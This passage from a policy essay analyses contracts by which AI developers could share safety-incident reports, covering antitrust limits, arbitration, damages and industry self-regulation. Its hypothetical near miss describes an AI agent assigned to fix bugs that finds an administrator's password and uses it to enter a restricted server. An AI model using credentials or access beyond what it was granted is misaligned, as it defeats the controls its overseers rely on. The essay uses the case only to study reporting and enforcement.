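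At Lab B, the warning goes to named security engineers who have no role in pricing or launch decisions. They may change Lab B's servers but may not forward the warning to the product team. An access log records who opened the warning. This separation also keeps Lab B's managers from learning how candid Lab A is, and a braided contract depends on that knowledge to build trust. The clearing body can partly make up for this by telling every developer's chief executive whether each report was complete and on time.

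An antitrust lawyer attends the engineers' call about the incident and keeps them to a written agenda. If someone from Lab B asks whether the repair will delay Lab A's launch, the lawyer stops the discussion, and the minutes record that nobody answered.

Membership must be open to any developer that meets published technical and security conditions, with fees that a small company can afford. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press because its rules let member newspapers keep competitors out of its news service. A closed group of five AI developers could face the same objection if its warnings gave members an advantage that other developers could not get.

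These safeguards do not give the developers immunity, but they provide evidence that the exchange serves safety and reveals no more than necessary. The clearing body also has to stay within its role. If it suggested that nobody launch a new model before a certain date, a court could conclude that the developers had used it to agree to limit output.

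## Who decides that a duty was broken, and what follows

Since the clearing body confirms dates but does not punish, somebody else has to decide whether a late report broke the contract and order any sanction. The parties could give that job to a court, an arbitrator, an auditor, an industry self-regulator or a state agency, or divide it among several of these.

### Five possible judges

| Judge | What it can see | What it can compel | Main drawback |
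|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Relevant evidence held by the parties or by outsiders | Testimony, documents, payment and obedience to its orders | Slow and largely public |
| Confidential arbitrator | What the contract and the arbitration rules oblige the parties to produce | Payment and performance, with a court's help if a party refuses | Weak powers over outsiders |
| Auditor | The records, systems and staff that the contract lists | Nothing directly | Cannot order a sanction |
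| Industry self-regulator | What its rules oblige members to provide | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Members may be free to leave |
| State agency | What a statute lets it demand | Documents, fines and sometimes a halt | Enforces the law, not the contract |

A court has the strongest powers. It can order a developer to produce its engineers' messages, and order a cloud provider that never signed the contract to produce computing records. But an American federal case that goes to trial typically takes about three years, and by then the model in dispute is obsolete. Judges can seal trade secrets, but the public has a general right to see court records, so a lawsuit could expose reports that the parties agreed to keep confidential.

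Arbitration suits rival developers better because they can appoint a panel that includes an engineer, require secrecy and set a short timetable. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions. American courts will set aside an award for fraud or bias, but not because the arbitrator misread the law, so a developer that loses has almost no way to correct a bad ruling. Arbitrators in the US can summon an outside witness to a hearing, but courts disagree about whether arbitrators can demand the witness's documents beforehand.

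An auditor sees more of a developer's daily work than arbitrators do, because it visits before anyone has complained. The contract can make the auditor's findings final on simple facts, such as the date of an alert, and leave excuses and sanctions to the arbitrators. If a developer shuts the auditor out, the auditor can only report the refusal, so the contract has to treat refusal as a breach.

A government agency cannot fine a developer for missing a deadline in a private contract, but it may have a role if the developer has publicized the contract. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's broken promise to its customers as deception. A developer that advertised its near-miss reporting and then hid a near miss could face action from the commission as well as from its rivals.

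### Remedies and their limits

If the contract fixes damages in advance, the arbitrator does not have to work out how much a late report harmed the other developers, which nobody could calculate with confidence. American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable compared with the loss that the parties expected or that actually occurred, and they strike down a larger sum as a penalty. They allow more latitude when the loss is hard to prove. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), a manufacturer had guaranteed to send a warehouse company at least 22,500 tons of powder for bagging. It sent 12,000 tons, and the contract required it to pay as though it had sent the full amount. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the clause, largely because it ignored the expense that the warehouse company had saved by not bagging the rest.

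This rule conflicts with the deterrence condition, which in the earlier example required a penalty above $250 million. The expected loss to rivals from one late report may be far smaller, so a court could refuse to enforce the clause.

English law is more flexible. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park. The operator lost nothing from the extra hour, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. Developers have an obvious interest in prompt warnings, so they could choose English law and arbitration in London. Under either law, it would help to record how they set the sum and to make it rise with the delay.

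If developers put money in escrow (held by a neutral third party), the escrow agent pays when the arbitrators rule, and nobody has to go to court to collect. If a developer deposits $60 million at 4% interest when it could have earned 10% by investing the money in its business, the deposit costs it $3.6 million a year. That is trivial for Google but a burden on a small developer, so deposits should vary with revenue. The rule against penalties still applies to a deposit, since the loser can ask a court to order the money returned.

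Cutting a developer off from other members' reports requires no money and no court. But this is dangerous, because a developer that has just hidden a failure is the one that most needs to hear about other members' failures. The parties can instead withhold useful but less urgent material, such as comparisons of failure rates, and keep sending urgent warnings.

Expulsion is the last step, and a developer that regrets signing may welcome it. The contract should therefore say that debts, confidentiality and limits on the use of rivals' reports still apply after a member leaves. Members also have to follow a fair procedure when they expel someone. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that it was not automatically illegal for a buying cooperative for office supplies to expel a shop without a hearing, but added that the answer could differ if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that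 competitors needed. A clearing body that holds every frontier developer's incident reports might well meet one of those conditions.

Publicizing a breach costs almost nothing and reaches customers, investors and regulators at once. But the threat of publicity also gives a developer another reason to hide the incident it was supposed to report. A notice that names the developer and the missed deadline, without describing the incident, would penalize developers for concealing incidents but not for reporting them. The parties should consent to such notices when they sign the agreement, because otherwise the first developer named may sue for defamation.

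### A near miss hidden for 60 days

Suppose five developers have signed the specimen clause on incident reports. On 1 March 2027, an AI agent assigned to fix software bugs at Lab A finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to open a restricted server. It changes nothing there. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and a responder opens an investigation, resets the password and closes the case that afternoon. A manager writes in a chat that the event is not worth a notice.

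The agent used a credential that Lab A had not authorised it to use, so a notice is due by 4 March, but Lab A does not send one. On 15 April, its named officer certifies that Lab A has reported every covered event it knows about. On 30 April, the auditor draws 10 of the quarter's 40 investigations at random, and this case is among them.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 April | The auditor reads the activity logs, finds no matching receipt from the clearing body and tells Lab A. |
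| 3 May | Lab A sends the first notice, 60 days late. |
| 5 May | The clearing body warns the other four developers. Two find passwords in similar folders. |
| 14 May | The auditor sends its findings to Lab A and to three arbitrators. |
| 28 May | Lab A files its defence. |
| 14 June | The arbitrators hold a one-day hearing. |
| 28 June | They rule. |
| 12 July | The escrow agent pays. |

Lab A argues that the agent was in a test, that nobody was harmed, and that the responder had not understood what the event meant. The arbitrators can reject all three arguments quickly, because Lab A recorded no test boundary before 1 March, the clause applies whether or not harm followed, and the 72 hours began when the alert was opened.

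It is much harder to decide whether the officer knowingly signed a false certificate. The chat shows what the manager knew, but there is no evidence that the officer had read it. The arbitrators find that the notice was late and that the charge about the certificate is unproven. If the contract had required the officer to compare the register of investigations with the clearing body's receipts before signing, the arbitrators could have ruled on whether the officer made the comparison, without having to decide what the officer knew.

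When they signed, the parties estimated that a two-month delay would expose each of the other four developers to an extra 0.5% chance of an accident costing $2 billion. That is an expected loss of $10 million each, or $40 million total. They therefore set the damages at $30 million for any report that an auditor finds first, plus $200,000 for each day of delay. For its 60-day delay, Lab A owes $30 million + 60 × $200,000 = $42 million, and each of the other four receives $10.5 million. Because the sum is close to the recorded estimate, Lab A would struggle to have it struck down as a penalty.

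Lab A must refill its deposit within 30 days. For six months it receives warnings but no comparative data, and the clearing body publishes a short notice of the missed deadline. For a year, the auditor examines 20 investigations a quarter instead of ten. Suppose silence about such an event is worth $10 million to Lab A. The original arrangement barely deterred it, because a 25% chance of paying $42 million is an expected loss of $10.5 million. Doubling the sample doubles the expected loss to $21 million.

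The ruling comes 59 days after the audit, and it would never have come if the responder had not opened an investigation.

### Promises without sanctions

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether documents each company had itself published by the end of 2024 show that it kept these commitments. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

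The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

The scores on information sharing bear most directly on process duties.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
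|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) |

All 16 companies had joined a forum, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but there was much less evidence that they shared information about risks with each other. A contract that required only membership of a body would probably produce a similar result.

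A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and confidential exchanges may have left no public record. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since a company gets credit for things it would have done anyway. These uncertainties follow partly from how the White House designed the commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor compliance, and that vague wording was a main reason scorers disagreed.

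The chemical industry has a longer and better-measured record. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. For many years no outside party checked whether members complied, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

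In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme can attract companies that want its good reputation without doing the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

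These studies measured emissions, not whether companies followed the codes, and companies did not join at random. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found a contrast in forestry, where the American paper industry's programme expelled companies that failed to comply and tended to attract cleaner ones. Nuclear peer review also had a regulator and an insurer behind it. The threat of losing something seems to affect who joins as well as how members behave.

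### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

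1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

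The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the president himself called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

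Parts of the accord could easily become process duties. Anyone with access to a company's records could check whether it had hired an outside auditor or whether a board committee had met. But the accord sets no deadlines, and each company's auditor reports to that company's own board. If Meta's auditor found that a control had failed, Google would have no right under the accord to be told. The third and fourth layers would be much more useful to rivals if a contract required the auditor's findings to go to the clearing body as well.

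### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent arrangement, an American standards body for frontier AI that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July. It would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the US.

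The government considered a similar plan that month, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese account of the negotiations, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on this, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported nine days later that they would go ahead without government oversight.

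The proposed body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first whose models it evaluated, though they could come under its standards if their models became capable enough. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was under discussion as a possible scientific adviser, and METR might itself seek accreditation as an auditor.

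*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but that its enforcement powers had not been settled. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

FINRA has statutory powers, which the Authority would lack. American securities law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally loses its business. A broker that refuses to hand over documents can lose its licence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Public representatives must also outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains.

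An AI developer that the Authority expelled could keep selling its models. It could also sue the Authority, whereas courts generally protect FINRA from lawsuits over its regulatory decisions. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Authority could gain some of FINRA's power through contracts that require deposits, audits and binding arbitration, but only over companies that agreed to them.

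### Should the industry judge itself?

The best argument for self-regulation is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Three companies that agree can start in months. In the US, they also would not displace a statute, since Congress was moving slowly and the White House was not pushing for new rules when the plan emerged.

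Developers also employ most of the people who understand frontier models. A self-regulator that pays well can hire some of them, so Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that independent standard-setting and auditing would be better than a regulator under White House control.

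The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the industry's model of supervision is mistaken. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would depend on the developer if it paid them as much as its own engineers, but would eventually apply for a job there if they earned a fifth as much. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

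Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reported. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute takes a middle position in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), arguing that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Smaller competitors suspect the leading American companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

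The most detailed official criticism of voluntary arrangements came in November from a committee of Britain's House of Commons. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) praises AISI's work but notes that it depends on the companies' goodwill. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when public and company assessments of a danger differ. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment and protection for whistleblowers. It wants elected governments to decide which risks society should accept.

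A contract could partly close the first two gaps for its signatories, because access and disclosure are procedures. It cannot settle the third, because a promise to other developers gives the public no say when Lab A considers a model safe and AISI does not. Self-regulation is therefore easiest to defend where the judge only has to establish what happened and when. An industry-funded body could still bias a finding about a late report, but it would have to contradict a timestamp. Its judgement that a model is safe enough to release would be much easier to bias and much harder to check.

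The parties can reduce the conflict of interest without waiting for a law. An outside arbitration institution could appoint the judges, and members could pay fees into a common fund so that no auditor depends on the company it inspects. The Council on Foreign Relations' article goes further and proposes that companies could fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of the standards. Paying for the standards without industry money would be harder to arrange because no neutral funder has yet offered the money.

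None of this addresses the worry that a private body will become an excuse for having no public one. Sacks's reaction to the accord gives that worry some support. The developers could partly address it by stating in their contract that any stricter law overrides the contract, and that they will not cite the contract as a reason to oppose such a law.

### Developers who never sign

A contract binds only its parties, so signatories can't fine a developer that could join but chooses not to. An American developer, for example, might stay out to gain an advantage over rivals that have to do the paperwork. Customers and insurers can still make membership worthwhile. A bank could buy AI services only from developers that accept audits, an insurer could charge higher premiums to developers that don't, and a government could make the reporting duties a condition of its own contracts.

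Chinese developers are harder to include. Arbitration is manageable, since China belongs to the New York Convention and the parties could hold hearings in Singapore. But Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing might be as suspicious of a foreign auditor's request. American export controls could also restrict what the clearing body sent to Chinese members. A Chinese member could perhaps give short incident notices, but inspecting its logs would probably require an agreement between the two governments. Amodei has proposed that the US and China coordinate directly on AI development.

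Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them and that they are hard to control after release. A developer that later signed the contract would still have no logs from the thousands of companies running copies of its model. The committee is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

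Competition from developers outside the agreement weakens some duties much more than others. If the nearest Chinese rival is 90 days behind, each two-week hold on a finished model uses up almost a sixth of that lead, while a confidential report about a server flaw uses up almost none of it. Signatories can also send basic warnings to developers that never signed, because an outsider that repairs the same flaw is less likely to cause an accident that harms everyone, and the warning reveals nothing about how the signatories train their models.
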